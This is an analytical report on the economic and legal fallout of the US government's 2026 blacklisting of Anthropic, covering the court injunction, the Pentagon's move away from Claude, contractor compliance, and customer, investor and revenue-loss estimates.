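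Some agencies could lawfully decline to buy Claude, because the injunction did not require any agency to buy it. Anthropic had asked Lin to block the government's policies, not to reinstate particular contracts, so an agency that had already ended a contract did not automatically have to revive it.

Anthropic's lawsuit left out much of the government, including the Justice, Agriculture and Labor departments, and the injunction did not name them. GSA's inclusion was therefore particularly valuable, because GSA could no longer cite the president's order to keep Claude out of channels that other agencies use.

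Lin's permanent injunction in August covers the Federal Housing Finance Agency but not its actions as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies it controls. The agency's director can therefore still keep the two companies from using Claude.

The government told Lin over the summer that agencies had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. She replied that this resulted from her injunction and did not show that the company would be safe without it. The government's statement is hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's remark in April that the Pentagon had canceled its contracts with Anthropic. The statement is more believable for the civilian agencies, and it suggests that many of their cutoffs in February and March did not become permanent cancellations.

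### How the Pentagon stopped using Claude

The Pentagon took far longer to stop using Anthropic's products than the civilian agencies did. On March 17 its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products then used in military operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that about 90 percent of classified work had moved to other models by September 10, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic. Michael said that the work on Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for analyzing military intelligence, had moved months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of September.

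*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a BBC story from October 5, reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products after missing its end-of-August target because so many systems contained Claude. Anthropic presumably still earned something from the Pentagon during the phase-out, so the "immediate" loss of $150 million a year probably happened in stages.

Anthropic might have lost much of this business without a blacklist, since the Pentagon was free to change suppliers and the two sides never agreed on terms. The revenue from the Pentagon's own contracts is therefore the part of Ramasamy's estimate that is hardest to blame on the government's unlawful acts. The civilian losses are easier to blame on those acts, since agencies such as the Treasury had no public quarrel with Anthropic over its terms and left because the president told them to. Bloomberg Government's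 *Trump Officials Fire Back at Anthropic Over AI Tool Ban* (2026) reported that the government disputed this in a March 17 filing, arguing that Anthropic's terms had become "unacceptable to the Executive Branch" as a whole, though a limit on autonomous weapons has little bearing on civilian work such as mortgage regulation.

Michael also told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and that the Pentagon now wanted several. If he meant it, Anthropic would have had to share the classified market eventually, and a forecast that assumed it would keep its early lead was too high. The change also means Anthropic would not regain its old position if the courts lifted the Section 4713 exclusion. Michael added that military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model, but he had led the effort to replace it and was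 not a neutral judge. Axios' insiders had said in March that Claude was far better for warfare than its rivals, which might need months to come close.

### Renewed interest in Mythos

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government were becoming interested in a newer Anthropic model, Mythos. Anthropic announced on April 7 that it would deploy Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, which includes finding flaws in software before attackers do. It briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand and later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. According to news reports that Anthropic submitted to Lin, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

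NASA is the clearest known case of a civilian agency returning to Anthropic, because it had cut off at least some access to the company's services only weeks earlier. The National Security Agency is a more surprising case because it is part of the Pentagon. Lin took the talks as evidence that the government did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

They are much weaker evidence that Anthropic recovered its federal income. Ramasamy told the court that the company had committed substantial resources to securing critical software "at no cost to national security customers". Agencies could therefore benefit from Mythos without replacing any of the revenue in his forecast.

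## How the label spread through defense contractors and their suppliers

The government often used Claude through contractors' products, and contractors also used it for their own work. The blacklist could make Anthropic lose customers that no official had directly told to stop using Claude. Within days, defense contractors were reviewing their use of Claude, and some lawyers were warning them about a wider ban than either statute allowed.

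### From a Pentagon contract to a supplier's software

A supply chain finding has little practical effect on a contractor until it is written into a contract. The Pentagon's regulations contain two standard clauses for carrying out Section 3252, one for requests for bids and one for the contracts that follow. Four trade groups, identified in court papers as the Industry Trade Associations (2026), explained in June that the Pentagon must include these clauses when it buys information technology that is a covered system, is part of one or is "in support of" one. Contracts for sensitive systems should therefore have had a term on supply chain risk before the dispute began. The March 5 memo added a specific prohibition on Anthropic, which officials were to write into every defense industry contract.

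A prime contractor is responsible to the Pentagon for everything it delivers, including parts made by other companies, so it can't safely promise to exclude Anthropic unless its subcontractors promise the same. Section 3252 also lets the Pentagon withhold approval of a particular subcontractor. A cautious prime contractor would copy the prohibition into its subcontracts and ask each subcontractor to confirm in writing that it complies. Each subcontractor would then need the same assurance from its own software suppliers.

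The restriction can easily widen as it passes from the Pentagon to contractors and their suppliers. If the Pentagon wants to know whether a command system contains Claude, the lawyers for a prime contractor with hundreds of subcontractors may find it simpler to ask each one whether it uses Claude at all. A subcontractor that uses Claude only for payroll must then either answer yes and explain, or stop using Claude and answer no. If it stops, Anthropic loses a customer the law didn't cover, even though no one misread the law. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which mostly represents small software developers, warned Judge Lin in June that customers might feel they had to "assume the worst" to protect their government contracts.

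Contractors also had less time than the government. Hegseth allowed the Pentagon up to six months to replace Claude, but the Section 3252 designation took effect at once. Microsoft (2026) objected in a brief on March 10, the day after Anthropic sued. Microsoft is a major military supplier and builds Anthropic's technology into products it sells to the Pentagon. It told Lin that contractors would have to review their contracts, find every Anthropic product, rebuild what they were selling without it and confirm that the new version still met the contract's requirements. If no substitute worked, a contractor might have to ask the Pentagon for a contract change or a waiver.

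Microsoft warned that this review could delay all Pentagon purchases of technology for covered systems. It gave no figures for the costs, and it was not neutral, since it had invested in Anthropic and worked with it. Its description of the work is still believable, because a company can't certify what is in a product without checking first.

### Finding Claude in a product

Some uses of Claude are easy to find because the company pays for access and can start by checking its bills. It may buy subscriptions so that its engineers can write and test code, or it may connect its own product to Claude through an application programming interface (API), which sends a customer's request to the model and returns the answer.

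Work that Claude has already done is much harder to find, because Claude Code produces text in the same format as code a person writes. The Association for Competitive Technology described a two-person startup that sells logistics software to a Pentagon prime contractor and used Claude Code to write all its testing software, though nothing in the product it ships would reveal this.

Unlike the startup, the companies in the association's other examples have no way of knowing whether Claude was used in the software they rely on. One defense contractor's developer uses more than 800 open-source packages, free software that other people maintain. Any of those people might have used Claude to fix or document their code. Another supplier manages its projects with an online tool whose maker rebuilt the interface using Claude Code. The supplier has no right under its contract to find out how the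 tool was built, and no software exists that could detect Claude's work and remove it.

In a March 13 brief, the Industry Trade Associations (2026) said that some companies use Claude to test the security of their products, including whether they meet government standards. Giving up Claude could therefore disrupt the testing a contractor needs to keep selling to the government.

The small developers' association based its examples on conversations with members and called them common scenarios, but it didn't name any companies. The examples are good evidence of how confusion could arise, but they are weak evidence of how often Anthropic lost a sale because of it.

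Most of these cases are also easier under the statutes than they first appear. An open-source package is not an Anthropic product just because a volunteer used Claude to speed up part of it. The government's lawyer had already agreed in March that the Section 3252 designation allowed a contractor to write military software with Claude Code. Hegseth's post makes the cases hard. The association asked about an engineer at a defense subcontractor who pastes a faulty function into Claude, asks what is wrong and then writes the repair herself. Claude contributes no code to the product, but her employer is conducting commercial activity with Anthropic if it pays for her subscription.

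The table sets out where a contractor might find Claude and whether removing it would reduce Anthropic's future income.

| Where Claude is used | Can the contractor find it? | Would Anthropic lose future income? |
|---|---|---|
| A product connected to Claude through an API | Yes | Yes |
| Staff subscriptions to Claude Code | Yes, if the company pays for them | Yes |
| The contractor's own code, written earlier with Claude | Only if staff kept records | No |
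| An open-source package that a volunteer edited with Claude | Usually not | No |
| A supplier's software, built with Claude | Only by asking the supplier | Only if the supplier stops using Claude |
| A cloud platform that offers Claude | Yes | Yes, from customers who don't follow Claude elsewhere |

Developers worried most about code Claude had already written, but those cases matter least to Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic was paid when Claude wrote the code, and a contractor that later rewrites it bears the whole cost. Anthropic loses income from these cases only if the scare persuades developers to stop using Claude for new work. Live connections and subscriptions, by contrast, bring in money every month, and a contractor can find them and often cancel them quickly.

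Anthropic's largest loss could have come from cloud platforms dropping Claude. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on February 28 that Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested in Anthropic and also supplied the military. Hegseth's post would have stopped such a cloud company from offering Claude even to civilian customers, which was one of the trade groups' worries. If a large platform had dropped Claude to protect its military business, thousands of companies outside defense might have had to find another way to buy it. Microsoft instead asked Lin to suspend the designation for existing contracts, which suggests that it wanted to keep the relationship.

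### What contractors read in the first week

Early press reports often described the ban as wider than the statutes allowed. On February 16, before the government had acted, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported that a designation would require companies doing business with the Pentagon to certify that they didn't use Claude in their own workflows. Anthropic had recently said that eight of the ten biggest US companies used Claude, so this requirement would have affected a lot of ordinary business. But Section 3252 doesn't cover a company's unrelated work, and neither Trump's post nor Hegseth's mentions certification.

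Axios' *Trump blacklists Anthropic* (2026) reported on February 27 that the label itself required every company that wanted military business to end its relationship with Anthropic. On March 2, Semafor's *Anthropic says yet to hear about US government blacklisting* (2026) described the designation as a ban on all military suppliers working with Anthropic. These are fair summaries of Hegseth's post, but they attribute its ban on commercial activity to the supply chain label, which has no such effect.

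The mistake is understandable because Hegseth announced the label and the ban in consecutive sentences, and there was no formal document to compare them with until March 3. Semafor quoted Amodei as saying that "all we've seen are tweets".

Reports described the designation's scope more narrowly once Anthropic had the letters. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers on March 5 that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected. The next day, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reported only that the designation could bar Anthropic from partnering with other companies on their defense work, which is much closer to the text of the law.

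Four days after reassuring its customers, Anthropic told the San Francisco court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Both statements can be true, because Amodei was describing what the law required and the company's executives were predicting what customers would do. But Anthropic also had a reason to emphasize the label's limited legal reach to customers and its wider commercial effects to judges.

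Early legal advice may not have reassured contractors much. The law firm Venable's alert *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, published just after the two posts, called the legal basis unclear but warned that the government might soon issue guidance telling contractors to separate from Anthropic on government work "and potentially even commercial work".

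Venable compared Hegseth's ban to Section 889 of the defense authorization act for 2019, often called the Huawei ban after the Chinese equipment maker. Section 889 forbids federal contractors to use certain telecommunications equipment even in work unrelated to the government, so contractors already knew that a ban could extend to their private business. The main difference, Venable pointed out, is that Congress had explicitly authorized the earlier ban, while nobody had identified a similar law behind Hegseth's. That is a strong legal objection to his ban, but compliance staff might still have remembered how much work the Huawei ban caused.

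Other major law firms more bluntly told government contractors to audit "their Anthropic exposure now" and "prepare to deploy alternatives". Lin quoted their alerts in her March opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic later gave her evidence of alerts suggesting that contractors might do best to reconsider their relationship with the company.

The lawyers could advise caution without thinking Hegseth was right. Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean at George Washington University's law school, told the Inquirer that his declaration was on "incredibly shaky ground". But preparing unnecessarily would cost a client some money, while ignoring the defense secretary might cost it a major contract. That difference alone made the alerts likely to lean toward caution. They help explain why contractors considered leaving, but they don't show how many did.

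### Why a contractor might leave anyway

A contractor deciding whether to keep Claude must weigh the cost of switching against the chance of losing military work. Suppose it expects $20 million in profit from the rest of a Pentagon contract, and moving to another AI model would cost $1 million. Dropping Claude is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing the contract by more than 5 percentage points, since 5 percent of $20 million is $1 million. Even a contractor that was 90 percent sure Hegseth's ban was unenforceable could therefore find it cheaper to switch.

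Winning a lawsuit would not necessarily protect a contractor. Judge Lin's August judgment in the US District Court for the Northern District of California called Hegseth's ban a "secondary boycott", an attempt to hurt one company by pressuring others not to deal with it. The Pentagon could enforce the ban quietly, so a contractor that lost work might never learn the reason, let alone prove it. The risk also doesn't depend on what a statute covers, because an official who wants to please Hegseth can penalize a company for using Anthropic's products in payroll as easily as in a weapons system.

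If Claude were harder to replace, and rebuilding the product would cost $10 million, the same contractor should drop Claude only if that reduced its chance of losing the contract by more than 50 percentage points. It would probably wait for the courts or ask for a waiver instead. The briefs describing how deeply Claude is embedded in other products support the contractors' complaint about costs, but they also suggest that some of Anthropic's revenue from contractors would have lasted longer than the early panic implied.

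A company with little military business might instead keep using Claude and stop supplying the Pentagon. The trade groups told Lin that technology companies would reconsider whether government work was worth the risk. A software maker that relies heavily on Claude and earns 1 percent of its profit from the military could lose less money by leaving the defense market than by dropping Claude.

Most contractors probably had easier choices than these. They could use another model for military work and keep Claude for everything else, which is roughly what the statutes called for. The small developers' association expected its members to do something similar by running separate development processes with different models, but complained that this would be expensive and inefficient. Contractors also gave up less by switching because good alternatives existed. A senior administration official told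 Axios in February that competing models were "just behind" Claude.

Microsoft also told Lin that continuing to work with Anthropic, "even where permissible", would bring new risks and costs because the government had labeled Anthropic a threat to national security. It said the government might later ban commercial dealings with Anthropic altogether. Smaller contractors, which lack Microsoft's large legal department, had good reason to be nervous about even lawful business with Anthropic.

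The contractor in this example ignores Anthropic's losses. Suppose it pays Anthropic $3 million a year and can buy a similar service elsewhere for the same price. If it switches, Anthropic loses $3 million in annual revenue, while the contractor pays only the one-time cost of switching. A weak threat can therefore do Anthropic a lot of damage if its customers can leave cheaply.

### Which contractors left

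The best documented case involves work for a civilian agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, told the court that a partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had replaced Claude with a competitor's model on an FDA project. Smith said the switch eliminated more than $100 million in expected revenue, according to the Reuters summary in The Standard.

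The $100 million figure is much less certain than the loss from a canceled contract because it describes a pipeline, or business a company hopes to win. The summary also doesn't give the period it covers. Even if the existing contract was worth $10 million a year, Anthropic would have needed ten years to earn $100 million, so Smith must have been counting on a long relationship, rapid growth or both. The public sector forecast that Thiyagu Ramasamy gave the court might also have included some of the money.

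It is also doubtful that the partner did more than the government asked. The FDA belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services, which had announced by March 2 that it would disable Claude, so the partner might have been following its customer's wishes. At least one other department, State, wanted Anthropic removed from its contractors' work as well as its own computers. Neither the Section 3252 designation nor the Pentagon's Section 4713 exclusion applied to an FDA project, so the president's order is the most likely cause.

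The evidence for defense contractors is broader and less specific. Lin found in March that contractors using Claude through an API on government work were assessing their reliance on Anthropic, "and in many cases looking to terminate" it. In August she described this as undisputed. The government's failure to dispute it strengthens Anthropic's claim, but doesn't show that the contractors actually left. Lin also noted in March that some customers had ended contracts, but she didn't identify them as defense contractors.

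In early March, an article on LightSource's website, apparently copied from a CNBC analysis, reported that defense contractors "are dropping Anthropic's technology". It described the designation as something the government had said it would do, which suggests that contractors were responding to the announcement before the Pentagon completed the legal process. This fits the idea that Hegseth's post drove the early departures more than the statutes did.

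The trade groups told Lin in March that contracts had been "terminated" and partnerships "frozen", but they gave no names or totals. They used nearly the same words in June, and Lin quoted the June version in her August judgment. The repetition makes it hard to tell whether contractors were still leaving in the spring or the groups were describing the first two weeks again. The law firm Crowell & Moring represented both the trade groups and Microsoft, so the similar arguments in their briefs are not entirely independent evidence.

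The groups said in March that they weren't defending Anthropic's side of the contract dispute and that the Pentagon could buy AI on whatever terms it liked. They wanted predictable rules for their own members. That makes their account of the confusion more credible than the same account from Anthropic alone, though they were still asking the court to rule for the company.

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, predicted that the company could lose between 50 and 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers that depend on the Pentagon. The public evidence about individual contractors is too limited to show where in that range the loss would have fallen, but it suggests that many were seriously considering leaving before the March injunction.

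### After the injunction

Even after Lin blocked Hegseth's ban, the law firm Taft advised contractors in *Federal Court Enjoins Trump Administration’s Anthropic Ban for Government Contractors* to treat the ruling with "measured caution". The government still had a week to seek emergency relief from a higher court, and Taft expected further appeals. The Section 4713 exclusion also still applied to what contractors delivered to the Pentagon.

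More than two months later, the trade groups were still complaining that members had spent months working out what the social media posts meant and whether they had to re-engineer their products. The small developers' association acknowledged that the government's lawyer had disclaimed the ban on commercial activity, but said the attempt to impose it had still created confusion. Lin thought the injunction had limited the immediate effects. That is probably true for contractors that had only begun to review their options.

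Even if an injunction suspended the ban, companies that had already switched might not return. The contractor in the earlier example has spent $1 million moving to another model and might have to spend a similar amount to move back. It would need to believe that the benefit of returning to Claude would exceed that cost, and that a higher court wouldn't revive the ban a few months later.

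## Commercial customers and investors who hesitated

Most of Anthropic's customers had no legal duty to stop using Claude. But in the ten days between the president's order and the lawsuit, some companies with no obvious link to defense paused, reduced or questioned their business with Anthropic. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, described several of these companies in his declaration, and Krishna Rao, the finance chief, described how investors reacted. Most of these customers wanted more time or easier terms, and few are known to have left.

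### Why companies outside defense hesitated

A bank or drug company answers to federal regulators even if it sells nothing to the government, so it may not want to be seen supporting a company the president has attacked. A cautious customer also could not rule out further government action against Anthropic. Trump had threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. At a hearing on March 10, Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, asked the government to promise not to retaliate further before the next hearing, for example through an executive order. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, James Harlow of the Justice Department replied, "I'm not prepared to offer any commitments on that issue."

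Executives also have to defend their choice of supplier to boards and clients. In its March opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that many large customers had signaled within days that "publicly doing business with Anthropic over competitors was not worth it." Because the concern was about doing business publicly, a company could avoid the controversy by keeping Claude and declining to appear in Anthropic's announcements. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, said the damage to the company's reputation had a "real but incalculable effect" on sales outside government. Since he called the effect incalculable, his statement does little to support an estimate in dollars.

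Other customers might have doubted that Anthropic could keep supplying them. A company that builds its software around Claude needs the model to keep running and improving for years. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out on March 2 that Nvidia does business with the military and also sells Anthropic chips that Anthropic cannot survive without. Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have ended those chip sales. A retailer with no military contracts could therefore have lost Claude because of Nvidia's contracts.

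Judge Lin's injunction later eased the worry about chips by blocking the ban on commercial activity, but it could not improve the president's attitude toward Anthropic's customers.

### What customers did in the first ten days

More than 100 enterprise customers, about one in 3,000 of Anthropic's business customers, contacted the company to express what Smith called "deep fear, confusion and doubt" about being associated with it. They probably accounted for a much larger share of revenue, because big companies are the most likely to have lawyers who write such letters. But asking a supplier about a news story takes little effort, and a customer that asks may be satisfied with the answer.

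Smith's individual cases show more, because they involve decisions about money. The clearest is a financial technology company that cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million. According to the Reuters summary in The Standard, the company said the "situation" with the Pentagon made it unwilling to commit to spending more on Claude. It still kept half of its contract, and could presumably buy more later if it became less nervous.

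A pharmaceutical company asked to shorten its contract by ten months. Mongan told Lin about the request at the March 10 hearing but didn't give the contract's value, at least in Bloomberg's account. A grocery chain canceled a meeting, but this is the weakest evidence of lost income among the cases because many sales meetings end without a sale.

Another financial services company paused talks on a new contract. The Reuters summary of Smith's declaration values the contract at $15 million, while Deccan Chronicle reports that Mongan put it at $50 million. Someone in the courtroom may have misheard "fifteen" as "fifty". The $15 million figure is safer because it comes from the written evidence.

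Two more financial firms would go ahead with deals worth a combined $80 million only if they could cancel at will. For example, a customer that signs a two-year, $40 million contract generally owes the full amount even if it leaves early, but with a right to cancel, it could leave after six months and owe only $10 million, assuming it spends evenly. The right would let the firms keep access to Claude while avoiding most of the risk that the government would make it unusable or embarrassing.

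If Anthropic agreed to these terms and the firms stayed, it would earn as much as before, but it could rely less on that income when deciding how much computing capacity to buy. The terms would therefore shift risk from the firms to Anthropic.

### The three deals worth more than $180 million

The largest figure in the customer evidence, more than $180 million, is also the easiest to count twice. Lin wrote in March that three deals together worth that amount "fell apart despite being on the verge of closing". The Reuters summary describes roughly $180 million in disrupted negotiations with financial institutions. It lists the $15 million pause separately but does not mention the two deals worth $80 million.

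The simplest explanation is that the $180 million includes those two deals, and that a third financial institution was negotiating a deal worth about $100 million. That estimate is just the $180 million minus the two deals' combined $80 million, and nobody has publicly described the third deal in any detail. Adding the $80 million to the $180 million would almost certainly count the two deals twice.

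Other combinations fit less well. The two deals and the paused contract make three, but they total only $95 million, or $130 million using Mongan's figure. Adding the $80 million to the more than $100 million in business that Anthropic expected from its partner on the Food and Drug Administration project produces the right total, but this is probably a coincidence. That partner already had a contract and was serving a health agency, so it hardly matches a financial institution about to sign a deal, and Reuters lists its departure as a separate loss. Still, the matching total is a good reason not to treat the third deal as an established fact.

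It is also unclear whether Anthropic lost these deals. Earlier in the same opinion, Lin wrote that deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars "have been delayed from closing", and she was probably describing mostly the same ones. Delayed deals might still close. "Delayed" is the better description for the two firms that wanted a cancellation right, because they would not have bargained over terms if they had given up on buying.

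In its August judgment, the US District Court for the Northern District of California again mentioned the 100 inquiries and the partner that switched models, but not the $180 million in deals. Those deals might have closed by then, or Lin might have had enough evidence without them.

If all three deals collapsed, Anthropic would have lost the full $180 million in 2026 revenue only if the contracts were due to run their full course that year. Two-year contracts starting in April, for example, with payments spread evenly, would have brought in about $68 million by the end of December.

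### Lost, delayed and renegotiated business

The table sorts the commercial cases by their status when Anthropic went to court. It leaves out the Food and Drug Administration partner because that case involved government work.

| Customer | What it did | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two financial firms | Wanted a right to cancel at will before signing | $80 million together | Delayed |
| Probably a third financial institution | Did not complete a deal | About $100 million, by subtraction | Delayed or lost |
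| Financial services company | Paused negotiations | $15 million | Delayed |
| Financial technology company | Halved its contract | $5 million reduction | Renegotiated |
| Pharmaceutical company | Asked to end its contract ten months early | Not public | Renegotiation requested |
| Grocery chain | Canceled a meeting | None | Lost sales opportunity |

The amounts add up to about $200 million, but only the $5 million reduction is clearly a loss. Another $95 million was still under negotiation or on hold, and the remaining $100 million depends on a deal whose size and outcome are uncertain. The total also leaves out the pharmaceutical company's ten months, which could be worth a lot if its contract was large.

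Lin also wrote in her opinion that some prospective customers withdrew from talks and others switched to competing AI tools. These were real losses, but she did not say how many companies were involved or give any amounts. The firmest cancellations she described came from three government contractors that either ended their contracts or were instructed by the government to do so. Those count as federal and contractor losses, and they support the view that companies closer to the government left more quickly.

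Krishna Rao's company-wide estimate of several billion dollars must therefore rest mainly on a forecast of how many other customers would react, since adding up the known commercial losses could not produce that figure.

### How far the customer evidence can be trusted

Several of Smith's sworn statements give an amount, an industry and a specific request, which makes them much better evidence than a general claim that customers were worried. The financial technology company also said why it had cut its spending, so Anthropic's executives did not have to guess. The government did not dispute the inquiries.

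Anthropic did not name the customers, and it had a good reason, since naming a company that feared attention from the administration would have drawn that attention. But without the names, outsiders cannot ask the customers whether Smith described their motives fairly.

Smith's choice of cases is a more serious limitation. As an Anthropic executive, he would naturally pick the customers that reacted most strongly. His examples don't show how many companies signed new contracts that week. Large sales often stall and customers often try to renegotiate, so it would also help to know how often this happens in an ordinary ten-day period. Without that comparison, some normal setbacks could look like effects of the blacklist.

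Customers also had a reason to exaggerate their fears to Anthropic. Almost any buyer benefits from a right to cancel and a smaller commitment, and a supplier in trouble is more likely to grant them. Lin noted that customers who shortened or reduced their contracts mentioned the government's measures "in some instances", so others apparently gave a different reason or none.

The evidence covers only about ten days, which could make the harm look either too large or too small. Some customers were probably alarmed by the two posts and relaxed once they learned how narrow the designation was. But a large bank can take weeks to decide whether to replace a supplier, and a customer whose contract ran until the summer did not need to decide in March. Smith's cases show that the blacklist disrupted sales outside defense, but they are too few and too early to show how much revenue Anthropic would have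 lost over the year.

### Why Anthropic needed investors' confidence

An investor's loss of confidence can harm Anthropic more widely than a customer's departure, because it can affect the company's ability to serve its customers. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduced much of Krishna Rao's declaration, in which he explained why. Anthropic had spent more than $10 billion on training its models and running them for users, about twice the revenue it had earned since it began selling them, and it expected to spend many billions more. It had raised more than $60 billion by selling shares to investors.

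Anthropic had also paid for some of its computing infrastructure through long-term financing. The companies that provide this financing need to believe that Anthropic will pay them for years. If they doubt it, they might ask for a higher return or refuse the next deal.

Krishna Rao described a loop in which losing customers and losing investment would make each other worse. If customers left, investors would expect slower growth and offer less money or worse terms. Anthropic would then buy less computing capacity, so it would train weaker models and have less capacity to serve users. More customers would leave, and investors would worry more. Rao said that if the measures stood and this happened, the result would be "almost impossible to reverse." An AI company is unusually exposed to such a loop because it has to pay for its next model before it can sell it.

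His theory went further than his direct evidence. On the weekend after the two posts, a major investor told him that the Pentagon had asked several of the investor's other portfolio companies about their use of Claude, and that those companies had become unsure whether they could keep using it. The investor was relaying what its companies had said, but the account suggests how the Pentagon could pressure an investor without mentioning its stake in Anthropic. A fund that also owns shares in defense startups has reason to worry that supporting Anthropic might hurt those startups.

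A different investor sent Krishna Rao a market analysis that called the designation a "sanction" and asserted that federal contractors could not do business with Anthropic at all. Rao also complained about a Yahoo article that, like other early press reports, took Hegseth's ban at face value.

As far as his declaration shows, neither investor had refused to provide money. Axios reported that about half of the $60 billion had arrived in February, so Anthropic was in no immediate danger of running out of cash. The blacklist was more likely to hurt the company at its next fundraising round.

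That harm would raise Anthropic's cost of capital rather than reduce its revenue. In February Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. If the valuation includes the new money, investors received about 8 percent of the company. Had the blacklist reduced the valuation by a fifth, to $304 billion, Anthropic would have had to sell almost 10 percent to raise the same amount. Existing shareholders would have borne the difference, and Anthropic's 2026 sales would not have changed. Adding shareholders' losses to Krishna Rao's revenue estimate would therefore be a mistake.

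### Divided investors and the withdrawal of 1789 Capital

Some investors were less alarmed than the finance chief. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, spoke to six Anthropic investors and found them divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds was disappointed that national security matters were being aired in public, but he expected no real damage because the Pentagon agreement was "really just one contract". Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the dispute would be a "net positive", with "millions of supporters won".

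Russell overlooks the contractors and commercial customers who might leave. Some early evidence supported Hable. Claude had become the most downloaded app in Apple's and Android's stores, and Anthropic said it had its most sign-ups ever on Monday, March 2. But people who download a free app out of sympathy may never pay for it, and the app's popularity would not reassure a bank that feared the administration.

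Six people are also a small sample of Anthropic's more than 270 investors, and the largest investors mattered most. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had met Hegseth and declined to take Anthropic's side when the dispute came up, Mathews wrote, citing Semafor. Jassy also met Amodei, and the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq approached other investors about finding a solution. Amazon supplies the military as well as Anthropic, so its caution is understandable. The large investors seem to have wanted the two sides to settle, and none of this shows that they were preparing to leave.

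The best-known investor to withdraw was 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. In 2026 it reportedly abandoned an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The firm may not have been responding to the blacklist, which began on February 27, because the dispute had been in the news since January.

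The firm is also a poor guide to what other investors would do. It promotes "America First" businesses and avoids companies it considers insufficiently supportive of the administration, including OpenAI. Trump Jr. has said he turned down major deals "where the ethoses don't align". An investor with those principles might have rejected Anthropic without any government order. The money was also modest for Anthropic, since $300 million, for example, would have been 1 percent of what it raised in February.

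Anthropic found plenty of other investors. The Next Web reported that it raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, about two and a half times February's. It went public on November 19 (Shultz, 2026, *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*). But Krishna Rao had warned of what would happen if the measures stood, and by May, Lin's injunction had been blocking most of them for weeks.

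## How Anthropic's finance chief estimated the total loss

Krishna Rao's team estimated the total loss at several billion dollars in two steps. It first worked out how much of Anthropic's 2026 revenue would be at risk under different interpretations of the government's measures, then adjusted for how likely customers were to adopt the strictest interpretation. Rao gave the San Francisco court the results in a few sentences and left out most of the underlying numbers.

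### From Pentagon work to the whole business

Rao's lowest estimate assumes that customers thought the measures barred Claude only from work for the Pentagon. In his declaration, reproduced by The Times of India, he wrote that this would put hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs the public sector business, had put existing and expected Pentagon contracts at a little over $150 million a year, and less than ten months of 2026 remained, so Rao's figure probably also includes contractors' use of Claude on Pentagon projects. It leaves out civilian agencies such as the Treasury, which had already dropped Claude on the president's order, so it isn't a minimum for the blacklist as a whole.

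Other customers might decide that any business with Anthropic would endanger their government contracts. Rao called this the "maximal" reading. It is even wider than Hegseth's post, because it covers contracts with any US agency, not just the military. Under this reading, a company that sells software to the Agriculture Department and nothing to the Pentagon could still drop Claude.

Rao estimated that Anthropic would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers dependent on the Pentagon if they took the broadest reading of the blacklist. He thought these customers were the most likely to read it that way. The Standard's summary omits this condition, which makes it look as if Rao expected Anthropic to lose at least half of this revenue however these customers read the blacklist.

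Rao's highest estimate, multiple billions of dollars, covers the entire business, "adjusting for how likely any given customer is to take a maximal reading". This adjustment makes the estimate more moderate than a worst case, which would assume that every customer took that reading. But Rao wrote that the measures "could" reduce revenue by this much, and it is unclear whether he meant the average outcome his team expected or the top of a range. The three estimates can't be added together because they overlap: a contractor's Pentagon project belongs in all of them.

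### The expected-loss calculation

Rao did not publish a formula, but his description fits a standard calculation of expected loss:

Expected loss = the sum, over all customer groups, of revenue × chance of a strict reading × share withdrawn

Revenue here means what Anthropic would have earned from the group during the rest of 2026 without the blacklist. The share withdrawn is the part of its spending that a customer would cancel if it read the measures strictly. Suppose a group of customers would have spent $1 billion, has a 40 percent chance of reading the measures strictly, and would then cut its spending by half. That group would add $200 million to the expected loss.

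The table works through the formula for the whole business. All its figures are invented, and Anthropic has published nothing like them.

| Customer group (invented figures) | Revenue | Chance of a strict reading | Share withdrawn | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon work, direct or through contractors | $0.4 billion | 100% | 75% | $0.3 billion |
| Defense contractors' other business | $1.6 billion | 75% | 75% | $0.9 billion |
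| Companies with other federal contracts | $6 billion | 40% | 50% | $1.2 billion |
| All other customers | $12 billion | 10% | 50% | $0.6 billion |
| Total | $20 billion | | | $3.0 billion |

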